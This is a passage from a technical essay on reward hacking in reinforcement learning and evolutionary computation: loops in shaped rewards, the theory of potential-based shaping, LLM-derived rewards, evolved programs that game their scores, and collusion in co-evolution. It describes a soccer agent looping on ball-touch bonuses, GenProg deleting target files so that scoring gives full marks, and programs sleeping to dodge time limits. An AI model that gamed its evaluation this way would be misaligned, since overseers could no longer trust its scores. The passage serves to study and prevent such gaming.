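Ng, Harada and Russell reported a second case, citing David Andre and Astro Teller, who had been training an agent to play soccer. Because possession matters in soccer, Andre and Teller added a reward for touching the ball. The agent learned to stay next to the ball and touch it as often as possible.

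The Brown University slides mention the same sort of mistake as a general warning, but here it happened to a particular system. The evidence is still thinner than for the bicycle. The published account is secondhand, a short illustration in a paper about something else, and it omits the size of the rewards and any record of how the agent played. It is believable mainly because the mechanism is so simple.

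It is also a much stronger example of a reward loop, as some invented numbers show. Let a goal be worth 1 point and end the game, and let each touch of the ball be worth $b$. An agent that touches the ball at every second step, with the bicycle's discount factor of 0.99, earns

$$b + 0.99^2\, b + 0.99^4\, b + \dots = \frac{b}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 50\,b .$$

Touching the ball forever is therefore better than scoring immediately whenever $b$ is more than about 0.02. Because the agent can collect the bonus repeatedly, even a seemingly modest bonus of a twentieth of a goal per touch would make the loop worth two and a half goals.

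Discounting does not prevent the reward loop in the soccer task because the loop is so short. One lap on the bicycle takes 673 steps if a step lasts a tenth of a second, and by then a reward has lost nearly all its value. The soccer agent gets its next reward two steps later, at 98 percent of full value. Whether a reward loop beats the intended task depends on how long each cycle takes and how much reward it gives. If the bonus was large enough, a more capable learner would not have helped Andre and Teller, because it would only have found the ball-touching policy sooner.

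### Charging for time instead

Other reward functions of the period had no loop to exploit. In the paper on macro-actions, Randløv tested a method for learning useful sequences of actions on several standard problems besides the bicycle. One was a race track, where the agent had to drive a car from a starting line to a finishing line in as few steps as possible. It received −1 for every step without reaching the finish and −2 for hitting the edge of the track. There was no positive reward anywhere, so going round in circles could only add to the bill. With the discount factor of 0.98 that Randløv used, driving around for ever is worth

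$$-\frac{1}{1 - 0.98} = -50,$$

while reaching the finish in 20 steps is worth about −17.

This arrangement is safer, but it loses some of the advantages of shaping. The agent still has to find the finish before it can learn that the penalties stop there. That was feasible on the race track, which had 9,115 reachable states, and the ordinary version of the algorithm learned the task in about 115 runs. An agent just learning to ride a bicycle fell over every few metres, so it was much less likely to reach a distant goal by accident.

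A designer can also make the task easier without changing the reward. *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem* (Randløv, 2000) explores this approach. It is closer to animal training, in which tasks gradually get harder, and it adds no bonus that an agent can collect repeatedly.

A time penalty can create its own loophole if the agent can end the run early and lose fewer points than it would by finishing. On Randløv's race track, the car lost 2 points for hitting the edge and still had to reach the finish. If a crash had ended the run, the best policy would have been to drive straight into the edge as soon as possible, losing a few points rather than the 17 lost by completing the course.

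## Potential-based shaping, which removes reward loops

Penalizing every step leaves an agent no loop to exploit, but gives it no hint about which way to go when it starts learning. In 1999 Ng and colleagues showed how a designer can add such hints without changing which policy is best. They traced the well-known "bugs" in shaping to bonuses that lacked a particular mathematical form.

To use that form, the designer attaches a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state $s$. When action $a$ takes the agent from state $s$ to state $s'$, the shaping reward is

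$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the task's own discount factor. The agent then learns from the original reward $R$ plus $F$. One can think of the potential as height on a map. The agent earns points for going up and pays for going down, so it cannot profit by walking round a hill and returning to where it started.

A policy is optimal under $R+F$ exactly when it is optimal under $R$, whatever numbers the designer picks for $\Phi$. This theorem holds for a task with finitely many states and a discount factor below 1. Without discounting, it also requires that every policy eventually reach a final state that the agent cannot leave and where it earns nothing more, and that this state have a potential of zero.

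Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based shaping is the only kind of change that is safe in every task, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

### Why the ranking of actions stays the same

Suppose an agent starts in state $s_0$ and passes through $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$. Its first three shaping rewards, discounted, add up to

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big]+\gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big]+\gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big].$$

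The term $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$. Only $\gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping, and after $T$ steps it gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

With finitely many states, the potential is bounded, so $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ approaches zero as $T$ grows. The total discounted shaping reward therefore approaches $-\Phi(s_0)$, whichever route the agent takes.

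Now write $Q(s,a)$ for the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows some fixed policy afterwards. Since shaping adds the same total whatever the agent does next, the value under the shaped reward is

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

If a state has a potential of −60 and its three actions are worth 10, 12 and 7 before shaping, shaping makes them worth 70, 72 and 67. The second action is still the best, by the same margin. This is true in every state, so the best policy stays the best. Shaping also changes a state's value by the same amount under every policy, so a policy that was slightly worse than the best is still worse by the same amount.

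Ng and colleagues reached the same result through the Bellman equation, which relates an action's value to the value of the best action in the next state. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides and rearranging turns the equation for the original task into the equation for the shaped one.

### Why other bonuses can change the best policy

The proof of the converse uses a task with only three states. From $s_1$ the agent can go straight to $s_3$ or make a detour through $s_2$, and nothing more happens after $s_3$. A potential-based reward gives the same discounted total on both routes. If a bonus is not potential-based, the totals differ for some choice of states. The difference, $\Delta$, is the extra shaping reward for the detour.

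The bonus becomes harmful if the original reward is $\Delta/2$ for the direct route and zero for the detour. In this example, which uses invented numbers, $\Delta$ is 3.

| Route | Original reward | Shaping bonus | Shaped total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Detour | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The bonus makes the detour better than the direct route, reversing the original preference. If $\Delta$ is negative, the same construction reverses the preference in the other direction. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) presents this construction, modelled on the one from 1999, and extends the theorem to games with several players. In these games, potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

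The converse means only that, for any other bonus, there is at least one task in which it does harm. A designer who knows exactly how the environment works may be able to show that a different bonus is harmless there, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the best policies of a given task. But people often use reinforcement learning because they lack an exact model of the environment, and then the general guarantee is more useful.

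### The bicycle with a potential

Toryn Klassen's lecture slides on Ng and colleagues describe a simplified bicycle that moves along a row of four positions towards a goal. Every move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. If each move to the right also earns a bonus of 3, a move right followed by a move left earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the agent can score more than 100 by going back and forth for long enough. Giving the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 keeps the bonus of 3 for moving right and adds a penalty of 3 for moving left. The pair of moves then loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus.

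For the simulated bicycle that rode in circles, a natural potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres. Without discounting, the shaping reward at each step is then the number of metres the agent moves closer to the goal. The lap estimated earlier has a radius of 30 metres and is about 1,000 metres from the goal. The agent earns 60 points going from the farthest point of the circle to the nearest and loses them on the way back, so its total shaping reward for a lap is zero.

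With discounting, the individual rewards look very different. Writing $d$ for the distance before a step and $d'$ for the distance after it, the shaping reward is

$$F = d-\gamma d' = (d-d') + (1-\gamma)\,d'.$$

The second part is positive wherever the agent goes. With one-second steps and a discount factor of 0.99, it adds about 10 points per step at this distance.

| Direction of travel | Shaping reward without discounting | Shaping reward with $\gamma = 0.99$ |
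|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the goal | +2.8 | +12.8 |
| At a constant distance | 0 | +10.0 |
| Straight away from the goal | −2.8 | +7.2 |

The agent now earns points even for riding away from the goal. A lap of 67 steps earns about 670 points. After six minutes, a circling agent has collected about 3,600 points, while one that rode to the goal has collected about 2,800. From these running totals alone, the potential would seem to have made the loop worse.

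However, the agent maximises the discounted sum, which is the same for both. Discounted to the start of the lap, the 670 points are worth 490. The agent is then back where it began, with future shaping rewards worth 1,000, which count for 510 because they come a lap later. The two amounts add up to 1,000, so the points from the lap only make up for the delay in collecting the rest. Riding straight to the goal also yields 1,000 points of discounted shaping reward, since the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$ in either case.

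Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that, contrary to a common misstatement, an agent can earn a positive shaping reward at every step of a cycle. The theorem implies only that the agent cannot raise its total shaped return by looping.

### Experiments with distances and flags

The theorem holds for any potential, including one that doesn't help the agent learn. Ng and colleagues suggested choosing a potential $\Phi$ that approximates the optimal value function $V^*(s)$, which gives the return from each state under the best policy. If $\Phi$ equalled $V^*$, every state in the shaped task would have an optimal value of zero, so the agent could find the best action by comparing only immediate rewards.

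They tested this idea in a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. The agent could try to move in four directions. A move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. Each step gave a reward of -1 and rewards were not discounted, so the value of a state was minus the expected number of steps to the goal.

Away from the walls, a random move is as likely to help as to hurt, so each attempt to approach the goal gains 0.8 of a square on average. This led to the potential

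$$\Phi_0(s) = -\frac{\text{moves to the goal}}{0.8}.$$

On a 10-by-10 grid, for example, the starting corner is 18 moves from the goal and has a potential of −22.5. The experiment compared agents with this potential, half of it, and no shaping. The halved potential is a poor estimate of each square's value but still ranks the squares correctly.

The second experiment used subgoals. The agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, which made five subgoals in all. With $n$ subgoals completed and $t$ as an estimate of the number of steps to the goal, the potential was

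$$\Phi_0(s) = -\frac{5-n-0.5}{5}\,t .$$

If $t$ is 50, the potential starts at −45 and rises by 10 with each flag. It does not change between flags, so the agent gets no shaping reward for wandering. The state records which flags have been collected, so going back to an old flag earns nothing. In the soccer case, a potential based on possession would have taken back the bonus each time the agent lost the ball.

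Ng and colleagues also tried a more finely tuned estimate for the flags. The experiments supported their view that potentials help in finding useful shaping rewards, and that even rough estimates can work. But the first grid was an easy case for a distance-based potential because it had no internal walls, so the number of rows and columns to the goal was also the length of the shortest path. In a maze, the same potential can lead an agent into a dead end.

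### A potential as a set of starting values

Four years later, *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) gave a simpler account of what this kind of shaping does. It compared two learners that each correct a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ with experience. One starts with some table $Q_0(s,a)$ and receives the shaping rewards, while the other starts with $Q_0(s,a)+\Phi(s)$ and receives no shaping rewards.

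Suppose both learners have the same experiences, every step gives a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. The first learner's table starts at zero. When it moves from a state with potential −10 to one with potential −9, it receives −1 for the step and +1 for the rise in potential. The total of 0 matches its estimate, so it makes no correction. The second learner estimated −10 before the move. It receives −1 for the step and estimates −9 for the rest, which adds up to −10, so it makes no correction either. If the move leads to a state with potential −11 instead, both learners have an error of −2 and lower their estimates.

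Wiewiora proved by induction that the corrections agree at every step, so the two tables always differ by exactly $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action in a state. The learners therefore behave identically as long as they choose actions by comparing estimates, as nearly all standard methods do. The proof is for the Q-learning algorithm, and Wiewiora says it extends to Sarsa with eligibility traces, the method Randløv and Alstrøm used for the bicycle.

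This equivalence explains why a bad potential cannot change the best policy. The potential acts as a first guess, which enough experience will overwrite. When the states fit in a table, a designer might as well use the guess as the starting estimates and leave the rewards unchanged. A bad guess can still slow learning. Wiewiora notes that a learner whose estimates start too low may need time exponential in the size of the task to reach the goal even once.

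Even a perfect potential can fail if the table's initial values don't suit it. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) gave an agent in a 25-by-25 grid the exact optimal values as its potential. With this potential, the best actions earn a shaped reward of zero and all others earn less. The agent learned quickly when every estimate started at zero, but when they all started at 1 or at −1, it had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 training steps.

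Estimates of 1 are too optimistic, so the agent keeps trying new actions. With estimates of −1, the first mediocre action it tries turns out better than expected, and the agent repeats it instead of looking for the best one. Müller and Kudenko propose adding a constant to the potential to correct the mismatch. This preserves the differences in potential between states but causes problems in tasks that end.

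### Episodes that end

In practice, agents usually train in separate episodes that end when the agent succeeds, fails or runs out of time. The sum of the shaping rewards still contains the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, which depends on the agent's final state. Marek Grześ pointed out in 2017 that this term can change which policy is best.

Suppose two bicycle rides start 1,000 metres from a goal and both end in a fall, one back at the start and the other 10 metres from the goal. Both score −1 under the original reward. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal and there is no discounting, shaping adds 990 points to the second ride and none to the first. The shaped reward therefore strongly favours falling near the goal, although the original reward did not.

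The remedy is to set the potential to zero in every state where an episode ends. Both rides then earn 1,000 points of shaping reward in total, so they differ only in the original reward. The last step has to supply the whole difference between 1,000 points and the shaping reward already received, so an agent that falls over at the starting point gets 1,000 points for that single step.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes another drawback. If only the goal carries a reward, all episodes that miss it get the same return, however close they came. The paper's method therefore keeps non-zero potentials at the end of an episode and gives up the general guarantee.

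Researchers also treat time limits differently. Müller and Kudenko say the state in which time runs out also needs a potential of zero. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, don't set that state's potential to zero, because after their limit of 324 steps, a discount factor of 0.99 has reduced the leftover term to about 4 percent of the potential.

The same problem affects the simplest change to a reward, which is adding a constant at every step. In a task that never ends, this is equivalent to using a constant potential and is harmless. In a task with episodes, it rewards or punishes the agent for prolonging them, as in the earlier example of a race car that crashes to avoid further time penalties.

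In design problems, the agent's task may be to choose the final state. *PhysEDA* (2026) applies potential-based shaping to placing components on a chip. Every episode starts from an empty layout, so the shaping total depends only on the finished layout. Shaping can therefore change which layout is best, unless all finished layouts have the same potential. *PhysEDA* designs its potential to correlate with the simulator's own reward, which should limit the damage but does not guarantee that the best layout stays the same.

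### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as training proceeds. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that this is safe if the shaping reward uses the right version at each end of the step:

$$F_k(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi_{k+1}(s')-\Phi_k(s).$$

Here $\Phi_k$ is the potential function used when the agent leaves $s$, and $\Phi_{k+1}$ is the one used when it arrives at $s'$. The next step starts with the same value, $\Phi_{k+1}(s')$, so the terms still cancel. If the potential of $s'$ changed from −40 to −30 between the agent's arrival and departure, 10 points would not cancel, and the agent could gain or lose reward from the change itself.

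Many current systems store old experiences and learn from them repeatedly, which makes this rule easy to break. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating a stored step. If the system recomputes only the potential of the state the step leads to, the potentials no longer cancel. Recomputing both potentials with the same current version is valid shaping at that moment, but each revision slightly changes the learner's task. Wiewiora's equivalence also fails when the potential changes, because no single set of starting values can reproduce its effect.

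Other extensions have had mixed success. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) credits Eck, Soh, Devlin and Kudenko with extending the method to tasks in which the agent cannot see the full state, by attaching potentials to its beliefs about the state. In 2015 Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues published a way to convert any ordinary bonus into a potential-based one, which would have spared designers from having to find a potential. But according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the conversion can still change which policy is best.

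### Faults in the original reward

The theorem holds whether or not the original reward expresses what the designer wants. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, the shaped and original rewards rank all policies in the same order, so if the original is a hackable proxy, the shaped reward is hackable in exactly the same way. A robot arm rewarded for the height of a red block's bottom face would still do best by flipping the block over, whatever potential its designers chose.

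Potential-based shaping would therefore have helped with the bicycle and the soccer agent, because in both cases the fault was in a bonus added to a reasonable goal. It would not have fixed Dantzig's diets, because the problem itself was flawed.

### What learners do in practice

The theorem is about optimal policies, but a real learner may end up with a policy that is far from optimal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured the difference in 160 training runs with PPO, a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent had to reach a goal across a nine-by-nine grid, passing through a single gap in either a wall or a line of lava. Stepping into the lava ended the episode. The agent had no memory and saw only an area five or seven squares wide in front of it.

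They compared four rewards. The first was given only for reaching the goal. The second and third added potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the length of the shortest path through the gap. The fourth gave a bonus for reducing the straight-line distance and no penalty for increasing it, much like the bicycle's reward. The table shows the average success rate over all of training, from 0 to 1, with ten runs per entry.

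| Barrier and width of view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | One-sided bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, 7 squares | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Lava, 7 squares | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Wall, 5 squares | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | Not tested |
| Lava, 5 squares | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | Not tested |

None of the 20 agents with the one-sided bonus learned the task. In testing, nearly all of their episodes ended in loops. Going back and forth between two neighbouring squares took six actions, including the turns, and repeating this forever earned about 2 points after discounting, roughly as much as reaching the goal. The agents with the straight-line potential used the same distances and mostly learned, which is good evidence that the missing penalty for moving away caused the failure.

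The shortest-path potential helped in the lava task, where unshaped agents failed mainly because they could not find the gap. The straight-line potential gave no clear benefit and more than doubled the number of early deaths. With the wider view, 53 percent of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava, compared with 23 percent without shaping.

This happened because potentials must be zero at the end of an episode. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava immediately earned about 0.5 points, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. The lava had no advantage over a whole episode, but early in training the agent's estimates did not reflect this.

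In the wall task with the narrower view, three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential never learned and went round in loops until time ran out, though the theorem rules out any lasting incentive to do so. Their failed episodes collected more undiscounted reward than successful ones, about 2.6 points compared with 2.1, for the same reason that the circling bicycle accumulates points. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that this had caused the failures. They added a constant to the potential so that an agent lost points for standing still instead of earning them, but two of ten new runs still failed. They do not know why. The experiment covers two small tasks and a single configuration of PPO, so the failure rates may not carry over to other settings.

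Some practitioners knowingly give up part of the guarantee. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid robot to run, with extra rewards for an upright body, a suitable height and symmetrical legs. They compared adding these rewards directly with using them as potentials. The potentials sped up learning only marginally, but the results depended much less on the weight given to each reward, which made the system easier to tune.

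To keep training stable, Jeon and colleagues left the discount factor out of the shaping reward while the agent went on discounting its return. The terms then no longer cancel completely. For a task without end, the discounted total becomes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_t).$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent in effect earns one percent of the potential at every step, which is a small direct reward for being in states the designer likes. This is probably harmless for a running robot that should stay upright anyway.

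### Potentials and rewards from language models

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses models that process both images and text to help learn the potentials, and relies on Devlin and Kudenko's result to keep revising them during training. If the model wrongly estimates how close a state is to the goal, the error can slow the agent's learning but does not change the best policy.

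*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) takes its potentials from a language model and acknowledges that a bad potential "can slow learning arbitrarily". Its pilot experiment omitted the shaping to save computation, so whether these potentials speed up learning is still unknown. *PGPO* (2026) borrows the idea for AI agents that work on a task over many turns. It estimates a potential for intermediate states from groups of attempts, then uses the differences between potentials to divide credit for the result among the turns.

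Other systems let a language model write the reward without requiring the potential-based form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) states that such rewards are not guaranteed to preserve the best policy. A bonus given once for a milestone cannot accumulate, though it can change which route the agent prefers. A bonus given at every step is more dangerous because it can make an agent put off finishing the task, as the soccer agent did when it stayed beside the ball.

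## Evolved programs and robots that scored well without doing the task

Potential-based shaping corrects rewards given step by step. An evolutionary algorithm usually gives each candidate a single score for a whole trial, so there are no intermediate bonuses to correct, and the outcome depends on what the fitness function measures.

### How the easiest way to score spreads

An evolutionary algorithm changes its candidates at random, whereas Eurisko had rules about which changes looked promising. Offspring inherit a program or a neural network from their parents. Only the score determines which candidates become parents, so a trick spreads as fast as a real skill with the same score.

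Suppose one candidate in a population of 100 has a trick that doubles its score, and each candidate's expected number of offspring is proportional to its score. Unless the trick dies out by chance at the start, the ratio of candidates with it to candidates without it doubles each generation, on average. After seven generations the ratio has gone from 1:99 to 128:99, and more than half the population has the trick.

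Tricks also tend to appear before skills when more of the possible changes lead to tricks. If one new candidate in 1,000 has a crude trick and one in a million has the beginnings of the intended skill, an algorithm that tests 100 new candidates per generation will take about 10 generations to find the trick and 10,000 to find the skill. By then, selection has had thousands of generations to refine the trick, and a clumsy first attempt at the task has to outscore it.

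Lehman and colleagues recount how Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small robots with two wheels and two light sensors. They wanted to see whether evolution would find a well-known design that steers towards a light by small corrections to the left and right. Many robots instead spun towards the light in loops, and some backed into it. Evolution was more likely to find spinning because a very large share of the possible settings produces it, whereas the well-known design needs a delicate balance between its connections. The easy solution was also a good one, since the spinning robots reached the light, coped better with high speeds and got stuck in corners less often.

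The software-repair program GenProg once "repaired" a sorting program by making it return an empty list. In another case, researchers scored each candidate program by how closely its output matched a target stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates got perfect scores at once, although they still didn't work. One candidate had deleted the target files, and the scoring code gave full marks when it had nothing to compare. This raised the scores of all the other candidates too, so the scores no longer distinguished between them. In another project, the researchers limited each candidate's processor time, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

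Selection can also favour traits that the fitness function doesn't measure. In early experiments with evolved programs, the programs filled up with code that did nothing. Suppose a program has 20 instructions and needs all of them. Any random change to an instruction hits working code. If the program also has 180 useless instructions, only one change in ten does. Both versions score the same, but the longer one is more likely to have offspring that still work. When researchers let the mutation rate evolve, it fell to zero for a similar reason. Most mutations are harmful, so avoiding them helps in the short run, but it also prevents any improvement.

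### A fitness function for avoiding obstacles

Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, wrote a fitness function that penalised several obvious tricks from the start. Their robot, the Khepera, was a cylinder 55 millimetres across with two wheels and eight infrared sensors that detected nearby objects. They put it in a loop of corridor 8 to 12 centimetres wide and wanted it to explore without hitting the walls. A small neural network turned the sensor readings into wheel speeds, and the algorithm evolved the strengths of the network's connections. The score was

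$$\Phi = V\,\bigl(1-\sqrt{\Delta v}\bigr)\,(1-i).$$

$V$ is the average speed of the two wheels, $\Delta v$ is the difference between their signed speeds, and $i$ is the reading of the most active sensor. All three run from 0 to 1. The robot could measure them itself, so the experiment needed no camera or observer.

The table applies the formula to simple behaviours. In it, $V$ is the average speed regardless of direction, and $\Delta v$ is 1 when the wheels turn at full speed in opposite directions. The figures for clumsy and competent driving are invented.

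| Behaviour | $V$ | $1-\sqrt{\Delta v}$ | $1-i$ | Product | Average of the three terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still in a clear space | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Spinning on the spot at full speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Driving at full speed against a wall | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Clumsy driving | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Competent driving | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.73 |

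The speed term excludes standing still, the straightness term excludes spinning, and the sensor term excludes running at walls, but only because Floreano and Mondada multiplied the terms. If they had averaged them, a robot that stood still would have scored 0.67 and a clumsy driver only 0.47, so standing still would have spread long before any robot learned to drive well. With the product, even a clumsy driver outscores a robot that does any of these three things.

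Because of the square root, even a small difference in wheel speed lowers the score noticeably; a $\Delta v$ of 0.04 reduces it by a fifth. But a robot scores higher by spinning at moderate speed than at full speed. If the wheels turn in opposite directions, each at a fraction $x$ of full speed, the score in a clear space is $x(1-\sqrt{x})$, which peaks at about 0.15 when $x$ is 4/9.

Most robots in the first generations rotated in place, and the best ones crept straight ahead at about 2 millimetres a second. The maximum speed was 80 millimetres a second, so creeping scored at most 0.025, and even a fairly slow spinner should have scored higher. The early spinners may have been even slower, or Floreano and Mondada may have calculated $V$ so that opposite wheel speeds cancelled out. Their short definition of $V$ is consistent with both explanations.

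By about the fiftieth generation, the best robots drove smoothly round the whole corridor without touching the walls. They never went faster than 48 millimetres a second, although the formula rewards speed. At the maximum possible speed, a robot would have travelled 24 millimetres between sensor readings, which came every 300 milliseconds, and the narrowest passages left it only about 25 millimetres to spare. The formula scores both directions of travel alike, but the robots came to drive with the six-sensor side in front because those that drove the other way got stuck in corners or failed to detect collisions.

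The formula still had at least one loophole: it did not measure whether the robot got anywhere. A robot that reversed at every action, going 24 millimetres forward and 24 back, could score as well as one that explored the corridor. Floreano and Mondada report no such behaviour. Their networks could in principle have produced it through the connections that fed each wheel's last command back into the next. But to keep reversing, a robot needed a combined inhibition of more than about 4 from those connections, and each connection's weight started between −0.5 and 0.5 and changed by at most 0.5 per mutation. Evolution could more easily produce driving along the corridor, through small changes that each raised the score.

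The robots therefore completed laps partly because of the corridor's shape. In a loop with narrow passages, a robot that drives fast and fairly straight while staying clear of the walls has to complete laps. In a large empty room, it would have scored nearly as well by driving in a wide circle in one corner. Floreano and Mondada also tested some of their best robots elsewhere, with unfamiliar objects and different lighting, and report that the robots avoided everything. These tests are better evidence of skill than the scores because they checked the behaviour the researchers wanted and not only the formula.

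In a follow-up, *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada removed some of the first experiment's constraints and added a battery charger. The evolved robots learned to find the charger and return to it periodically. The fitness function didn't need a term for homing, because a robot that recharged could keep accumulating fitness.

### The fish that did not school

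Obstacle avoidance can be scored with a three-term formula, but other tasks are much harder to score. In 1996 Zaera, Cliff and Bruten reported an attempt to evolve neural networks that would make simulated fish swim as a school. They tried to use the rules of Boids, Craig Reynolds's program for simulating flocks, in which each animal stays near its neighbours, avoids colliding with them and matches their direction and speed.

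Ward and colleagues explain in *Evolving Collective Behavior in an Artificial Ecology* that the rules did not capture everything that makes a group of fish a school. Zaera, Cliff and Bruten had looked for a better measure and wrote that they knew of no study that used "a quantitative scalar measure of schooling". They concluded that the hard part was writing the evaluation. People can recognise a school by sight, but the algorithm needed a number for every attempt.

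Simple measures of schooling would reward the wrong behaviour. Fish would score highest for closeness by packing into a motionless clump, and highest for swimming in the same direction if they all swam north and ignored each other. Rewarding both, along with speed, could produce a tight bunch that swims north until it reaches the edge of the tank. A measure of closeness would also penalise fish for splitting up to get round a predator and then rejoining, as a real school does. The experimenter can keep adding terms, but then has to decide how much each should count, and may by then have designed much of the behaviour by hand.

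Unlike in the GenProg case of the deleted files, the researchers in this experiment had no satisfactory score to exploit. Later work made some progress by changing what it scored. Rewarding individual agents for following Reynolds's rules tended to produce small, separate flocks, while scoring the whole group at once could produce a single flock. Ward and colleagues instead favoured an artificial ecology in which simulated creatures gain and lose energy and the experimenter does not score schooling at all. The drawback is that the experimenter cannot require schooling if the creatures find another way to live.

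Even a measure that experts rely on can give high scores to wrong solutions. Marc Schoenauer used evolution to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions, with a standard criterion from geology as the fitness function. The best-scoring layouts were chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks. An expert said that nobody with "even the smallest experience in seismic data" could consider them a solution. The criterion had worked for geologists because they would never have proposed such layouts.

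### Collusion between evolving players

Co-evolution is another way to avoid writing a detailed measure, because each candidate's score depends on how it does against other candidates that are also evolving. In *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag*, Reynolds evolved programs that chased and evaded one another in simulated vehicles. Each program's fitness came from games against randomly chosen opponents in the same population. Play was very poor at first but improved as slightly better strategies exploited the weaknesses of others.

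Results against such opponents measure relative skill, which is only a proxy for how well a candidate plays. Two players can keep getting good enough results against each other without improving. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) called this a "mediocre stable state" and described it as a form of collusion. They compared it to a class in which the teacher asks easy questions and the students give good evaluations in return.

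Suppose two programs draw every game and earn half a point each time. A mutant starts playing to win, which takes it into unfamiliar positions where it wins 30 percent of its games, draws 20 percent and loses 50 percent. It averages 0.4 points, so it has fewer offspring than the programs that draw. Its descendants might have learned to win most of those games, but its line dies out before they can. Selection preserves habits that keep both scores steady, so the programs can cooperate without intending to.

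In a game without draws, players can still tie a match by taking turns to lose. In Pollack and Blair's experiment, a champion played four games against a slightly altered copy of itself and changed only if the copy won at least three. If each player lost every other game by opening badly, every match would end 2–2 and the champion would never change.

Blair and Pollack, in *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, explain how collusion can also narrow the range of play. Suppose nine games in ten follow one opening. Winning an extra 10 percent of the games with that opening raises a player's overall win rate by 9 percentage points, while the same improvement in all other games raises it by only 1. Players therefore specialise in the common opening, which gives them more reason to steer games into it, and as it becomes more common, specialising in it helps even more. Opponents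 can break this cycle by learning to counter the opening. But if both sides can choose the opening and both have specialised in it, the cycle may start again, with both sides reinforcing it. An outsider who plays something else can then beat them both.

In 1998, Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack discussed mediocre stable states as one of the general obstacles to open-ended co-evolution. The problem also appeared between evolved players in an online game by Funes, Sklar and colleagues. A short summary in a bibliography of genetic programming calls it "live and let live". The researchers also had people play against the programs, and people played 22,494 games in two months. The summary describes the programs' improvement, from 28 to 35 percent, as marginal. Human opponents are less likely to settle into a comfortable routine with a program, but they play far too slowly to provide as many games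 as evolution usually needs.

Pollack and Blair's own program is mainly evidence about how to avoid collusion. Its neural network had 3,980 adjustable weights, all starting at zero. It learned only by playing altered copies of itself and moving its weights 5 percent of the way towards those of any copy that won its match. After 100,000 generations it won 40 percent of its games against Pubeval, a fairly strong program that had not evolved with it. The outside opponent mattered because two colluding players could have kept drawing level with each other forever.

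They thought the nature of backgammon explained the success. The game has no draws, and the dice force players into many different positions. Throwing a game is also difficult, because a player who is trying to lose can still win through a few lucky rolls. When the network played itself, each side's chance of winning usually stayed between 15 and 85 percent while the two sets of pieces could still block each other. The hypothesis is plausible, but neither paper reports changing the rules of backgammon one at a time to find out which one prevents collusion.

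Gerald Tesauro, who had written the most successful backgammon program of the time, disputed part of the result. In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (1998), he tested his own networks from 1992 against Pubeval and found that they did substantially better than Pollack and Blair's. That weakens their claim that his learning method had mattered little, but not their explanation of collusion, since his networks had also learned by playing themselves without becoming stuck.

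### Faults in simulators and Jakobi's noise

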